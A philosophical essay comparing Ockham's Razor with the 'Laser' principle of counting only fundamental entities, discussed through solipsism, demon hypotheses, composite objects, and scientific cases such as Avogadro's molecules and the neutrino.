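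A solipsist can still posit a law that produces these results, but it would have to be a strange one. The numeral 1867 looks no more like 3023, which is also prime, than like 1387, which is not. A law linking numerals to the word "prime" would therefore have to depend on a mathematical property that was absent from Schwitzgebel's experience when the word appeared. To explain the second experiment, a law would have to make items he had heard and forgotten reappear later in what he saw. Appealing to dreams does not help much with the chess, because moves in dreams are usually vague or unrealistic, whereas he could check the strength of these moves afterwards.

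Schwitzgebel and Moore also consider a solipsist who adopts every prediction that realism makes. They call this hypothesis defective by ordinary scientific standards, because its defender tailors it to a rival's predictions and derives no new ones from it. The experiments cannot refute this solipsist, and Schwitzgebel and Moore don't claim otherwise. But the experiments do show that a solipsist must either fail to predict some experiences or add to the theory, so a supporter of the total count can deny that other things are equal.

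### One deceiver instead of a world

The experiments support positing much less than the realist's 10⁸⁰ atoms. As Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge, the external world they argue for could be material, divine or an evil demon, provided it can support intelligence. A demon who feeds experiences to one victim could calculate primes, remember lists and win at chess. This theory posits two minds and nothing else. Someone who abandons solipsism because it explains too little, but still wants as few entities as possible, should apparently accept the demon theory rather than realism.

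Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, asks whether simplicity can help against deceivers of this kind. Bradley assumes that the sceptical and realist hypotheses both entail all our evidence, so any difference in their probability must come from their initial probabilities. Bradley then adapts Huemer's two reasons for giving simpler theories a higher initial probability. A world without simulations has one layer of reality, and a world in which someone builds a convincing simulation has two. The simulated people might build another, and so on without limit. Since the number of layers has a minimum but no maximum, Bradley gives a single layer the highest probability. Hypotheses with more layers also come in more versions, since Newton's laws, for example, may or may not hold in each layer. Each version therefore gets a smaller share of the probability.

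Bradley finds that this gives realism only modest support. One layer is more probable than any other particular number, but all the simulation hypotheses together are more probable than realism.

Even this modest support depends on counting layers rather than entities. A demon's victim lives in an apparent world inside a real one, but these two layers may contain only two entities, the demon's mind and the victim's. When Huemer explained his argument, he measured complexity by the number of entities, and by that measure the demon hypothesis is far simpler than realism.

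A supporter of the total count therefore has to find some explanatory fault in the demon hypothesis as well. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel, whom Schwitzgebel and Moore quote, suggests one. Being spherical explains why a thing behaves like a sphere, but if something that isn't a sphere behaves like one, "this will call for a more extended explanation". The demon has to keep track of where every apparent ball is and how it would roll. The theory has few entities only because the demon's plans contain the complexity of a world. This is a good reason to reject the demon hypothesis, but it concerns how much a theory has to specify, not how many entities it has.

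### Which measures avoid the result

Counting only fundamental entities still favours solipsism if particles are fundamental, because there are at least 10⁸⁰ particles and the solipsist posits only one stream of experience. The Laser applied to tokens then has the same problem as the Razor, so the argument gives no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser.

| What one counts | Solipsism | Realism with fundamental particles | Realism with a fundamental universe |
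|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1 | More than 10⁸⁰ | More than 10⁸⁰ |
| Fundamental tokens | 1 | At least 10⁸⁰ | 1 |
| Fundamental types | 1 | About 17 | 1 |

Counting fundamental types reduces solipsism's advantage but does not eliminate it. Physicists recognise about 17 types of elementary particle, and the solipsist posits one type of thing. A realist can get the number down to one by classing all particles as matter. *Solipsism is underrated*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the two theories this way. Matter is the only basic category in one and the author's own mind is the only one in the other, so the theories tie. But a dualist has two basic categories, mind and matter, and still loses to the solipsist. The tie also depends on how broadly one draws the categories, and it seems wrong for the case against solipsism to rest on that.

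On Schaffer's priority monism, solipsism and its rival also tie in the number of fundamental tokens, because the atoms, the cats and the solipsist's own experiences all derive from one fundamental universe. Existence monism, as Schaffer calls it in *From Nihilism to Monism*, is the stronger view that the world is the only concrete object and has no parts. This view would tie with solipsism even if every concrete object counted. But existence monists must deny that there are any atoms or cats, which most people who reject solipsism want to keep.

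These ties remove a supposed advantage of solipsism, but they don't show that realism is better. A solipsist who posits one thing of one kind can match any realist on these measures, because no realist can posit fewer than one of either. The choice between the two views therefore depends on which explains better.

Counting assumptions is the only method by which realism might turn out simpler than solipsism. The solipsist's claim that "only my experience exists" is brief, but it does not specify which experiences occur. As one commenter on *Solipsism is underrated* objects, a solipsist could experience anything, and orderly streams of experience are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The solipsist must therefore describe the order as well. Listing the experiences of an 80-year life at only one bit a second would take about 2.5 billion bits, whereas Hutter guessed that the laws of physics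 would take about 160,000. Stating a separate law for each regularity, such as the one for prime numbers, would also soon make the theory longer than the laws of physics.

The solipsist's theory would be shorter if it borrowed physics and said that experiences occur as if there were a world with these laws. Another commenter on the post thinks that a solipsist who had to predict everything would end up with the same laws in a different vocabulary. The two theories would then be almost equally long, because both would need the laws, whatever starting conditions and chance events the experiences depend on, and a rule for deriving experiences from brain states. The poster conceded that the theories might be comparable in complexity, but still counted it against materialism that nobody can explain how matter gives rise to experience.

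Description length therefore counts heavily against a solipsist who invents separate laws of experience, but very little against one who uses the realist's laws. The second solipsist has to add that the world used in the calculation is not real, and realists can reasonably find that addition unmotivated. But this solipsist and the realist do the same calculation, and its length does not settle whether the world it describes exists.

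### Colonists nobody will ever see

Russell's cat comes back hungry, so its life out of sight explains something we observe. Things that never come back are a harder case for the total count. In Yudkowsky's example, a spaceship travels beyond the reach of any signal. The theory that the ship survives and the theory that it vanishes arguably have the same total count, because they posit the same ship and disagree only about how long it lasts. The counts differ if the ship carries colonists who have children after contact becomes impossible. The children are additional entities, and nothing we will ever observe depends on them.

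The children explain nothing we observe, so the Razor, on the usual reading of "without necessity", seems to imply that we shouldn't posit them. This matters in practice because, if someone asks us to pay for the voyage for the colonists' sake, we have to decide whether anyone will exist to benefit.

Yudkowsky deals with such cases by asking where the belief comes from. We accept certain laws because they explain what we observe, and those laws imply that the ship and its colonists continue to exist. Believing in the colonists is therefore part of believing the laws, and denying that they or the ship still exist would require an extra law. By contrast, the laws do not imply that a particular speck of dust hit the ship on its way, so believing this without evidence would require a separate assumption.

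A supporter of the Razor can adopt this reasoning in two ways. One is to count an entity as necessary if it follows from laws that we need. The children then do not count against the theory, however many there are, but the supporter has given up the claim that every additional entity counts against a theory. The other is to say that each child counts against the theory, but that the extra law would be a greater disadvantage. This still counts every entity, but it only works if even a very large number of children cannot together outweigh the law.

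### What an extra entity can cost

Someone who treats the Razor as one consideration among several can say that realism's explanatory advantages outweigh the penalty for its additional entities. Whether they do, and so how much the solipsism argument proves, again depends on how quickly that penalty grows with the number of entities.

Suppose each additional entity multiplies a theory's probability by 0.9, the figure used earlier for independent existence claims. A theory with 10⁸⁰ atoms would then have a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10⁸⁰, about 10⁷⁹ bits behind a theory with one entity. A factor of 0.999999 would not help noticeably. No one could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to make up the difference, so anyone who applies a fixed penalty for each entity is committed to solipsism or the demon hypothesis.

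The penalty might instead grow with the logarithm of the number of entities, as it roughly does when one measures description length. The realist's 10⁸⁰ atoms would then add a penalty of about 266 bits, which evidence can outweigh. A solipsist who has no law for prime numbers should expect the spreadsheet's verdicts to be right about half the time, so each correct verdict favours realism by about one bit. Schwitzgebel's two tests produced 40 correct verdicts, counting the two that he first marked wrong by mistake. Seven such pairs of tests would favour realism by about 280 bits, more than the penalty.

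A penalty that grows slowly with the number of entities is also more plausible than a fixed penalty for each one, because existence claims are not independent. Once a hypothesis posits a billion electrons, positing one more adds hardly any risk of error. Counting tables, cats and planets also makes little difference. There are presumably fewer of them than atoms, and even doubling the number of entities would add only one bit. But if every combination of atoms counts as a further object, the logarithm is about 10⁸⁰, and evidence again cannot overcome the penalty on realism. A supporter of the Razor must either deny that most of these combinations form further objects or stop counting them.

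## Theories with the same foundations and different added entities

Solipsists and realists disagree about what is fundamental as well as about how much exists, so their dispute cannot isolate whether derived entities count against a theory. A better test is a pair of theories that agree on everything fundamental (the base, or F). The sparse theory holds that F is all there is, and the rich theory adds entities that exist in virtue of F. Other things being equal, the Razor favours the sparse theory and the Laser favours neither.

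### Three sorts of addition

Some additions to a base are fundamental rather than derived. Suppose F is a complete inventory of the physical world, and a theory adds immaterial minds that do not exist in virtue of anything physical. These minds are new fundamental entities, so they count against the theory under both principles. Adding them to F also lowers the theory's probability. If F has a probability of 0.7 and the minds have a probability of 0.1 given F, the theory with both has a probability of 0.07.

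Other additions are derived, and the base necessitates some of them, meaning that they must exist if the fundamental things exist as they do. Many philosophers think this is true of sets. On their view, if two particles exist, the set of those two particles must exist too.

The base may also leave open which derived entities exist. A theory that lists ten types of string, but not how the strings combine, does not settle what they make up. Baron and Tallant note that the same number of atoms may ground more derived entities when arranged coherently than when scattered. Some philosophers go further and hold that even a complete description of the base could leave open which derived entities exist, because the particles in a table might have had exactly the same arrangement and composed nothing.

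| Addition to F | Example | Counts under the Razor | Counts under the Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fundamental entity | An immaterial mind | Yes | Yes |
| Derived entity that F necessitates | The set of two particles | Yes | No |
| Derived entity that F leaves open | A particle that the strings may or may not make up | Yes | No |

The Laser treats the last two rows alike, although the last one involves a claim that could be false even if everything in F is true. If a theory can add any derived entities without becoming less simple, it should be able to add the ones that the base necessitates.

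### Bennett's argument from necessitation

Bennett argues that these entities are indeed free. According to the rich theory, the fundamental things necessitate the derived ones, so she takes its statements about the fundamental things to entail its statements about the derived ones. She then cites a theorem of probability:

If A entails B, then P(A) = P(A and B).

"Rex is a spaniel" is exactly as probable as "Rex is a spaniel and Rex is a dog", because every spaniel is a dog. Bennett concludes that the rich theory's additional entities likewise do not make it less probable.

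The theorem is about logical entailment, and few people think it is a contradiction to accept particles and deny tables. Thunder points this out but considers it a quibble, because he finds the theorem just as plausible for metaphysical necessity, which is supposed to connect particles with tables. But the distinction matters. Even if water could not have existed without hydrogen, a chemist in 1700 could have been certain that there was water and had no reason to believe in hydrogen. A necessary connection makes two claims equally probable only for somebody who knows about it, and the sparse and rich theories disagree about whether F necessitates anything further.

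Da Vee objects that Bennett calculates every probability on the assumption that the rich theory is right. Thunder thinks Bennett assumes this only when calculating the probability of the rich theory's own additions, and he sees nothing obviously wrong with that. But the assumption undermines her conclusion that the two theories are equally likely. If F necessitates tables, the theory that F is all there is cannot be true, so its probability is zero. The theorem shows only that the rich theory is as probable as F itself, which includes no claim about tables, not that it is as probable as a theory on which there are no tables.

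Thunder mainly objects that the theorem doesn't justify ignoring what a theory entails. If a theory entails a contradiction, its probability is zero, whether or not anybody has stated the contradiction. Accepting A therefore already involves any risk involved in accepting B. Suppose our evidence gives F a probability of 0.7, and we then discover that F necessitates many further entities. A supporter of the Razor can then lower the probability of F to some number *n* below 0.7. The theorem still holds, since F and "F and the further entities" both have a probability of *n*.

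People reason like this in ordinary life. Suppose a witness's report makes it 0.7 probable that Smith was in Paris at noon. If we learn that Smith could have got there only by private plane, the report becomes less credible, because it now requires something unlikely. If he could have got there only by an ordinary train, we would hardly change our minds. The effect depends on how probable the additional thing was to begin with. Someone who lowers the probability of F because it necessitates tables must therefore already think tables improbable, and a supporter of the Laser does not. Thunder has shown that the Razor is consistent with the theorem, which is all he set out to show, but he has not given an independent reason to lower the probability of F.

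Even if F does become less probable, this does not help the sparse theory. Once everyone agrees that the particles necessitate tables, nobody can accept the particles and leave out the tables. F's lower probability matters only when F is compared with a different base.

### Free or already paid for

Bennett's other argument starts from the way philosophers often describe derived entities. David Lewis called them ontologically innocent, and David Armstrong called them a free lunch. It is hard to explain what this means, because most philosophers who say it do not think that derived entities are identical with fundamental ones. Bennett thinks the Laser explains it. On her view, derived entities are innocent because they do not make a theory less simple in the way that matters when choosing between theories.

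Thunder borrows a different explanation from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If accepting the particles already commits us to the table, then mentioning the table adds no new commitment. The table may still have made the theory less probable, but it did so when we accepted the particles. This explains the innocence of derived entities equally well, so their innocence is no reason to prefer the Laser. Da Vee denies that derived entities are innocent, but Thunder's reply does not depend on whether they are.

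Hawley's explanation works only if the particles necessitate the table. Someone who doubts this can accept particles without thereby committing to tables.

Thunder also considers philosophers who find it obvious that derived entities do not count. He suspects that some of them are really relying on the idea of innocence. In any case, other philosophers find the Razor equally obvious, and he sees no more intuitive support for one principle than for the other.

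### The probability of the bridging principle

The arithmetic is clearer if one separates the base from the bridging principle, B, which together with F guarantees the derived entities. Suppose F has a probability of 0.7 and B has a probability of 0.6 given F. Then:

P(F and B) = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

P(F and not B) = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

P(F) = 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7

The rich theory has a probability of 0.42. If the derived entities exist only if B is true, the sparse theory has a probability of 0.28. Somebody who accepts F and takes no position on B accepts something with a probability of 0.7. The rich theory is therefore riskier than F by itself, as supporters of the Razor maintain, but it is more probable than the theory that F is all there is. Other values of P(B|F) give other results:

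| Probability of B given F | F, silent about B | F and B | F and not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Bennett's theorem describes the last row, in which F leaves no doubt about B.

Thunder supposes that learning B would lower the probability of F. The same figures also show when this would happen. By the definition of conditional probability, P(F|B) is 0.42 divided by P(B). If F and B are independent, P(B) is 0.6, and learning B leaves the probability of F at 0.7. But B might mean only that either F is false or there are tables. B is then certain to be true if F is false, so P(B) is 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72, and learning B lowers the probability of F to about 0.58. In general, learning B makes F less probable only if B is less likely when F is true than when F is false.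 There is no obvious reason to think that a general principle about when things compose a whole meets this condition.

Thunder also keeps the probability of F at 0.7 if it turns out that F does not necessitate the further entities. This is coherent only if the original 0.7 was already based on that assumption. Otherwise, if one answer to whether F necessitates them would lower the probability of F, the other must raise it, because the original figure is an average of the probabilities of F given each answer.

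Two people who agree about P(F) and P(B|F) will agree about every figure in the table, whichever entities they count. So their dispute about counting becomes a dispute about how probable B is. A supporter of the Razor can still argue that B is less probable the more entities it generates, but it is hard to believe that each entity lowers the probability separately. Consider the principle that every combination of two or more objects forms a whole. Given ten marbles, it generates 1,013 further objects. If each of these multiplied the principle's probability by 0.9, that probability would be below 10⁻⁴⁶, and we could reject the principle with near certainty just by counting marbles. Philosophers who reject it usually do so because some of the objects seem absurd, not because there are so many.

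### Silence and denial

The sparse theory is riskier than it looks because it denies that the derived entities exist. Sober distinguishes two razors for cases where our evidence favors neither the existence of something nor its nonexistence. With the agnostic razor, which he calls the razor of silence, we suspend judgment about whether it exists, and with the atheistic razor, or razor of denial, we conclude that it does not.

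According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, John Stuart Mill used the razor of silence when he wrote that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B if A is enough. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's methodological behaviourism also stayed silent about inner mental states rather than denying them. His predecessor C. Lloyd Morgan used the razor of denial, holding that if a lower mental faculty can explain an animal's behaviour, we should deny that a higher one is present.

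Silence is always at least as probable as either alternative in the table. Denial is more probable than affirmation only when P(B|F) is below 0.5. A philosopher who accepts particles and rejects tables therefore cannot claim to be taking the cautious position, since "there are particles but no tables" adds a claim to "there are particles", just as "there are particles and tables" does.

Sober justifies the razor of silence by the fact that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Velasco's 2018 review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors* disputes this justification. F and "F and B" are not rivals, since a person can believe both. Suspending judgement about any belief makes it more probable that all of a person's remaining beliefs are true, but this is not a reason to give up beliefs. If B is true, someone who stays silent about it misses a truth.

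Velasco also asks what it means for evidence not to discriminate between hypotheses. Sober usually compares how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. If it would be equally probable either way, the evidence does not discriminate, but the hypothesis may still have any probability. Nothing we know distinguishes one ticket in a large, fair lottery from the others, yet we should believe that it will lose. We should also deny that there are gremlins bowling in the attic, even though gremlins would explain the noise very well. But Velasco is nearly certain that there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door, although from his office he has no direct evidence about it. Whether silence, denial or affirmation is reasonable depends on how probable the thing was at the start.

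Tables and their particles are such a case, since everything would look the same whether or not the particles composed anything. Observation therefore cannot change P(B|F), and the choice between the theories depends on the value we gave P(B|F) for other reasons. Supporters of the Razor need that value to be low, but the razor of silence does not show that it is low.

### Dave's additional particles

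Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra accept that adding derived entities does not always make a theory worse, but they think it does when the entities explain nothing. They adapt an argument from a paper that the philosopher E. C. Barnes published in 2000. Suppose theory T posits 10 fundamental entities and entails all the available evidence, E. Let *d* be the further claim that 10 derived entities exist. Since T already guarantees E, observing E makes no difference to the probability of *d* given T:

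P(d | T and E) = P(d | T)

The theory that combines T with *d* also entails and explains E, but this gives no support to *d*, because T does all the work. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra then argue as follows:

1. If no evidence whatsoever confirms *d*, then *d* is rationally unacceptable.
2. The fact that E does not confirm *d* makes it more probable that no evidence does.
3. So the fact that E does not confirm *d* makes it more probable that *d* is rationally unacceptable.

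Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra continue the story of Esther and Feng. Another physicist, Dave, adds 200 particles to Feng's theory and says that Feng's strings ground them. Feng's theory already explains all the evidence, so nothing supports Dave's particles. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra conclude that the combined theory is worse, even though it has the same fundamental entities as Feng's. If the particles later helped to explain something, they would no longer count against the theory, but because they had become useful rather than because they were derived.

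Most people would agree about Dave. But under the equation, an unconfirmed claim keeps the same probability, so the argument does not show that it becomes less probable. If *d* had a probability of 0.6 given T before anyone observed E, it still has a probability of 0.6 afterwards. The theory with *d* is less probable than T alone, but only because it makes a further claim. The same would be true of any addition that T does not guarantee.

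The evidence also gives no support to the claim that the 10 derived entities do not exist, so the same three steps make that claim more likely to be unacceptable too. The argument therefore supports making no claim about whether superfluous entities exist, whereas the sparse theory entails that they do not.

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra do not require evidence to come from experience, and they allow that a claim is acceptable if it follows logically from compelling premises. Dave has no bridging principle, but somebody with good philosophical reasons to accept one has evidence for the tables that follow from it, so the argument gives no reason to object to those tables.

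The argument also applies regardless of the number of additions, because one idle particle is as unconfirmed as 200. It is an argument against superfluous claims, whether about fundamental entities, derived entities or laws. A supporter of the Laser could accept a rule against such claims without counting derived entities.

Barnes offered a bolder version, in which a superfluous entity probably does not exist, because if it existed, some evidence would require it, and none does. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra avoid the first premise because it sounds like verificationism, which ties the truth or meaning of a claim to our ability to test it. But the premise is plausible for some entities. If Dave's particles were of a kind that should appear in a detector, failing to detect them would be evidence against them. The premise is not plausible for tables, because no experiment would come out differently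 if particles arranged in the shape of a table composed nothing.

### What Charlie and Zibeon share

Baron and Tallant's case of Charlie and Zibeon looks like an ideal test of whether derived entities count. Both theories posit the same 10 types of string, but these make up 100 types of particle in Charlie's theory and only 20 in Zibeon's. It may seem that we prefer Zibeon's theory because it has fewer derived types.

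But Zibeon's theory is also more unified, as Baron and Tallant admit, and two theories can share a list of fundamental types and still differ about other fundamental matters. If the strings combine in 100 ways according to Charlie and in 20 according to Zibeon, they disagree about how the strings behave. Charlie makes more claims about the fundamental level, and any of these could be false. A supporter of the Laser can prefer Zibeon's theory for this reason, but the Laser itself doesn't support that preference, because it counts fundamental entities and not claims about how they combine.

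Alternatively, Charlie and Zibeon might agree about every string and every combination, but Charlie believes that 100 of the combinations make up particles and Zibeon believes that only 20 do. They would then disagree only about a bridging principle. This comparison would test the Laser, but it is no longer obvious that Zibeon's theory is better. Their disagreement resembles the dispute about whether particles compose tables, and people are likely to judge it the same way.

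Dave's theory is ambiguous in the same way. If the strings have to combine in 200 further ways to make up his particles, he has added 200 claims about the strings without evidence for any of them, which is enough to explain why his theory is worse than Feng's. If he adds no claims about the strings and only insists that the existing combinations make up more things than Feng noticed, any mistake he has made is philosophical.

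### Huemer on philosophical disputes

The reasons for preferring smaller theories in science may not apply to philosophy. Huemer examined four accounts of why economy is a virtue in science and tried to apply each to two philosophical disputes. One is between physicalists, who hold that physical states fix all mental states, and dualists, who deny this. The other is about whether universals exist, such as a redness that all red things share. Realists believe they do, and nominalists in this dispute deny it.

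As Huemer describes the first dispute, both sides believe in mental states and physical states but disagree about how the two are related. Huemer takes this to support Sober's 1981 point that reducing one thing to another is not a real application of Ockham's razor, because it does not deny the existence of anything. If mental states exist in virtue of physical ones, the total count can be the same for physicalists and dualists, and only the fundamental count favours physicalism. If instead a pain is identical with a brain event, the physicalist counts one event where the dualist counts two, so the total count favours physicalism as well.

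The first account of economy relies on the record of science. Scientists have preferred simple theories and have been very successful, and on this account the best explanation is that their methods, including this preference, lead to the truth. Huemer replies that philosophers have not reached the same degree of consensus or produced successful predictions and technology. One might still argue by analogy from science to philosophy, but we could judge the analogy only if we knew why simplicity works in science, and the record of science does not explain that.

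The second account needs a scale with a minimum and no maximum, such as the number of new planets an astronomer might posit. Physicalism and dualism are not steps on such a scale. Huemer considers them two of the four main answers to the question of how mind and matter are related. The others are idealism, on which everything is mental, and neutral monism, on which both derive from something else. Similarly, realism and nominalism are the two possible answers to the question of whether universals exist.

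On the third account, each large theory is less probable than each small one because there are more large theories to share the probability. But if we sort theories of mind by how many basic kinds they recognise, physicalism shares the one-kind class with idealism and neutral monism, while dualism has the two-kind class to itself, which would favour dualism. Huemer does not draw that conclusion, because he thinks this way of sorting theories is too arbitrary to support any probabilities.

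The likelihood account, which Huemer prefers in science, favours theories that allow fewer possible observations. A dualist can accommodate any correlation between mental states and brain states by positing a suitable law, and a physicalist can do so just as easily by adjusting which physical states fix which mental ones. Huemer argues that physicalism could also survive the discovery of brain events with no known physical cause, because physicalists could posit an unknown one. He adds that a theory gains support from a risky prediction only once the prediction comes true, and nobody has yet found complete physical causes for all brain events.

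The same account gives nominalists no advantage. If they can explain why some things are red, they can presumably explain any other pattern of colours and shapes, as realists can. If they cannot explain it, the evidence refutes them. Sentences such as "yellow is a colour", which seem to be about universals, create a similar problem. If nominalism predicts that these sentences should seem false, it is wrong. If it predicts that we can always restate them without mentioning universals, the prediction has not come true, because nobody has adequately restated them all. If it predicts neither, it is no riskier than realism.

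Huemer concludes that economy in entities probably has no value as evidence in typical philosophical disputes. He admits that he has considered only two examples and that there may be a better account of economy. Baron and Tallant think he goes too far, because Tallant has used the likelihood account to defend presentism, the view that only present things exist. Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, also defends the use of simplicity in metaphysics against several objections, but offers no direct argument for it. Sober takes a position between these. According to Steel's 2016 review of *Ockham's Razors*, Sober thinks parsimony matters only when it serves another standard, such as likelihood or accurate prediction, and that whether it does depends on the details of each case.

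### Tables and other composite objects

Philosophers who agree about particles still disagree about when particles compose something. Nihilists think they never do, and universalists think they always do, however scattered the particles are. Most other people hold a moderate view, on which there are tables but no object made up of an eyebrow and a shirt. All three views are equally simple by the Laser. Nihilism is the simplest by the Razor, followed by the moderate view and then universalism. If simplicity is measured by description length, nihilism and universalism are tied, because "never" and "always" are equally short. The moderate view comes last, because a principle that admits all the ordinary objects and excludes all the strange ones would probably be long.

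Universalists who count tokens will choose the same theory whether they use the Razor or the Laser. Each additional particle adds more wholes, so the theory with fewer particles also has fewer objects. Baron and Tallant point out that if derived and fundamental entities always increased together, nobody would have a reason to replace one principle with the other. The principles conflict only when people disagree about what the particles compose, and therefore about B.

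Huemer's four accounts do not favour nihilism either. The record of science is no more relevant here than in his own examples. All three views predict the same observations, so likelihood does not distinguish between them. The number of possible wholes has a maximum once we have fixed the particles, so an account that relies on there being no maximum does not apply. Three particles, for example, can compose at most three pairs and one trio, unless we allow two wholes with exactly the same parts.

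The third account gives a more surprising result. There are 16 possible theories about which of these four wholes exist. Suppose each possible total, from none to four, is equally likely.

| Number of wholes | Number of theories | Probability of each theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | About 0.033 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Nihilism and universalism each have a probability of 0.2, and every theory in between is less probable. The reasoning that favoured small theories when there was no upper limit now favours the largest theory as much as the smallest. This result depends on how we group the possibilities, as does Huemer's own way of sorting theories of mind. If we instead gave all 16 theories the same probability, none would have an advantage.

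Some nihilists have reasons that do not depend on counting objects. Sider thinks that common sense and perception give only weak reasons to reject nihilism, according to the abstract of his *Against Parthood* on PhilArchive. He takes more seriously the objection that the physics of spacetime seems to need composite objects, but he answers that sets can take their place. Three particles have seven non-empty sets but only four wholes. If we posited the sets just to replace the wholes, this would be a loss under the Razor. If sets exist in virtue of their members, it would be neither a gain nor a loss under the Laser, which doesn't count the wholes either. The exchange reduces the total only for someone who already accepts sets for other purposes, such as mathematics.

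## Which count scientists have used

Most people agree that scientists prefer simple theories, so one way to settle which entities count towards simplicity is to look at which ones scientists economise on. Baron and Tallant think scientists economise on derived entities as well as fundamental ones, and that this is a reason to reject the Laser. They assume a weak form of naturalism, on which philosophers should not adopt a principle of theory choice that conflicts with successful choices in science. If chemists were right to prefer a theory because it posited fewer atoms, and atoms are derived, then derived entities count.

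Suitable cases are rarer than the razor's reputation suggests. Baker points out in *Occam's Razor in science* (2007) that scientists who invoke the razor often mean only that simple laws or few hypotheses are better, and that they don't always follow the principles they announce. Some physicists have followed the opposite rule, that whatever the laws of nature allow probably exists. In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics permits magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. He inferred that they exist, because "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it".

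A useful case needs two theories that fit the evidence about equally well, one of which posits less but is not clearly better in other ways. The standard textbook example does not meet these conditions. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré kept the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, by assuming that moving bodies shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide it. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether, but Baker points out that it was also more unified and had simpler laws, so physicists had other reasons to prefer it.

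### Avogadro's molecules

To explain the volumes in which gases combine, Amedeo Avogadro assumed in 1811 that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of particles. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, so the reaction produces twice as many steam particles as it uses oxygen particles. Avogadro concluded that each oxygen particle is a molecule that splits in half, and so contains at least two atoms. Hydrogen particles must also contain at least two atoms, because three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen make two volumes of ammonia, and three hydrogen particles cannot be divided equally between two ammonia molecules unless they can split.

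Two is the smallest number of atoms that works, but Nolan points out that any even number would explain the same volumes if the atoms were light enough. For example, a hydrogen molecule could have 22 atoms, a nitrogen molecule 48, and an ammonia molecule 33 of hydrogen and 24 of nitrogen. Baron and Tallant compare molecules of 2, 4, 8 and 1,024 atoms, where each of the 1,024 atoms has 1/512 of the weight of Avogadro's. A ban on idle entities does not exclude the larger numbers, because every atom contributes to the explanation. Yet two is clearly the better hypothesis, and chemists still accept it. Baron and Tallant conclude that the number of atoms matters even though atoms are derived.

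They accept that Avogadro probably never considered the larger numbers, and ask only whether economy justifies his choice. André-Marie Ampère did propose four atoms per molecule, for geometrical reasons that later chemists rejected or ignored. Nolan mentions this to show that other considerations can outweigh economy.

Another reason to prefer two atoms per oxygen molecule does not depend on counting. A molecule with four atoms could split four ways, so one volume of oxygen could yield four volumes of some product. A molecule with 1,024 atoms could yield 1,024 volumes. Chemists have never obtained more than two. Baron and Tallant make a similar point and infer that hypotheses with more atoms per molecule need an extra law to keep the atoms together. They think this explains why fewer atoms are better. But a supporter of the Laser can say that the extra law makes these hypotheses worse, whether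 or not the number of atoms matters.

Suppose we add the law that the 512 light atoms in each half of a molecule never separate in a reaction. Under the hypothesis, what chemists call an atom then has 512 parts. Nobody in 1811 had any reason to believe this, but atoms do have parts. An ordinary oxygen molecule contains 16 protons, 16 neutrons and 16 electrons, and their discovery gave chemists no reason to reconsider whether the molecule has two atoms. Avogadro's hypothesis minimises the number of parts that must be able to separate to explain the reactions, not the total number of things in a molecule. This fits the narrower principle that Jansson and Tallant defend, on which we count only the entities that an explanation involves.

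The Laser may also apply to this case. Baron and Tallant know of no metaphysical theory on which atoms are fundamental, but a chemist in 1811 could have thought that nothing was smaller. That chemist could have applied the Laser to tokens and chosen two atoms over 1,024. Even if atoms are derived, 1,024 atoms would require at least 1,024 particles if each needs its own, while two atoms could require only two particles.

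Baron and Tallant reply that the Laser would then lead to the right theory for the wrong reason, because chemists were comparing numbers of atoms and ignoring what atoms are made of. This reply is hard to reconcile with their statement that they are not describing how Avogadro reasoned. If they are asking only what justifies his choice, it doesn't matter that he never thought about fundamental entities. The case is a bigger problem for Schaffer. On his priority monism, every hypothesis about the number of atoms posits the same number of fundamental entities, so the Laser cannot explain why a hypothesis of two atoms is better than one of 1,024.

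### The neutrino

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Physicists in the 1920s found that the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away, and half a unit of spin (a particle's built-in angular momentum) also seemed to disappear. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli instead suggested that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy and spin, and Enrico Fermi developed this idea into a theory he published in 1934. Physicists accepted a new kind of particle to keep an existing law, much as astronomers had accepted Neptune.

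They also assumed that each decay released one such particle, the neutrino. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, asks why they were right not to consider ten neutrinos, each with a spin of 1/20. He thinks the one-neutrino hypothesis explains more. By the 1930s experimenters had studied many kinds of decay and had never found 1/20 or 9/20 of a unit of spin missing. A physicist who takes neutrinos to have a spin of 1/2 can explain this by supposing that no particle has a smaller spin, but one who takes them to have a spin of 1/20 needs some other explanation, such as a version of the pairing law that Jansson and Tallant discuss.

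Scientists had given Baker other explanations. One was that the nine additional neutrinos would contribute nothing, but on the ten-neutrino hypothesis each supplies a tenth of the missing spin. Another was that physicists already knew of particles with a spin of 1/2, such as the electron. This cannot explain why two neutrinos with a spin of 1/4 seem more plausible than 207 with a spin of 1/414, since both values would have been new. Some scientists also appealed to the past success of guesses that posited few entities. Baker doubts that such guesses have been so successful, since oxygen molecules turned out to have two atoms rather than one, and he thinks that any such success would need explaining.

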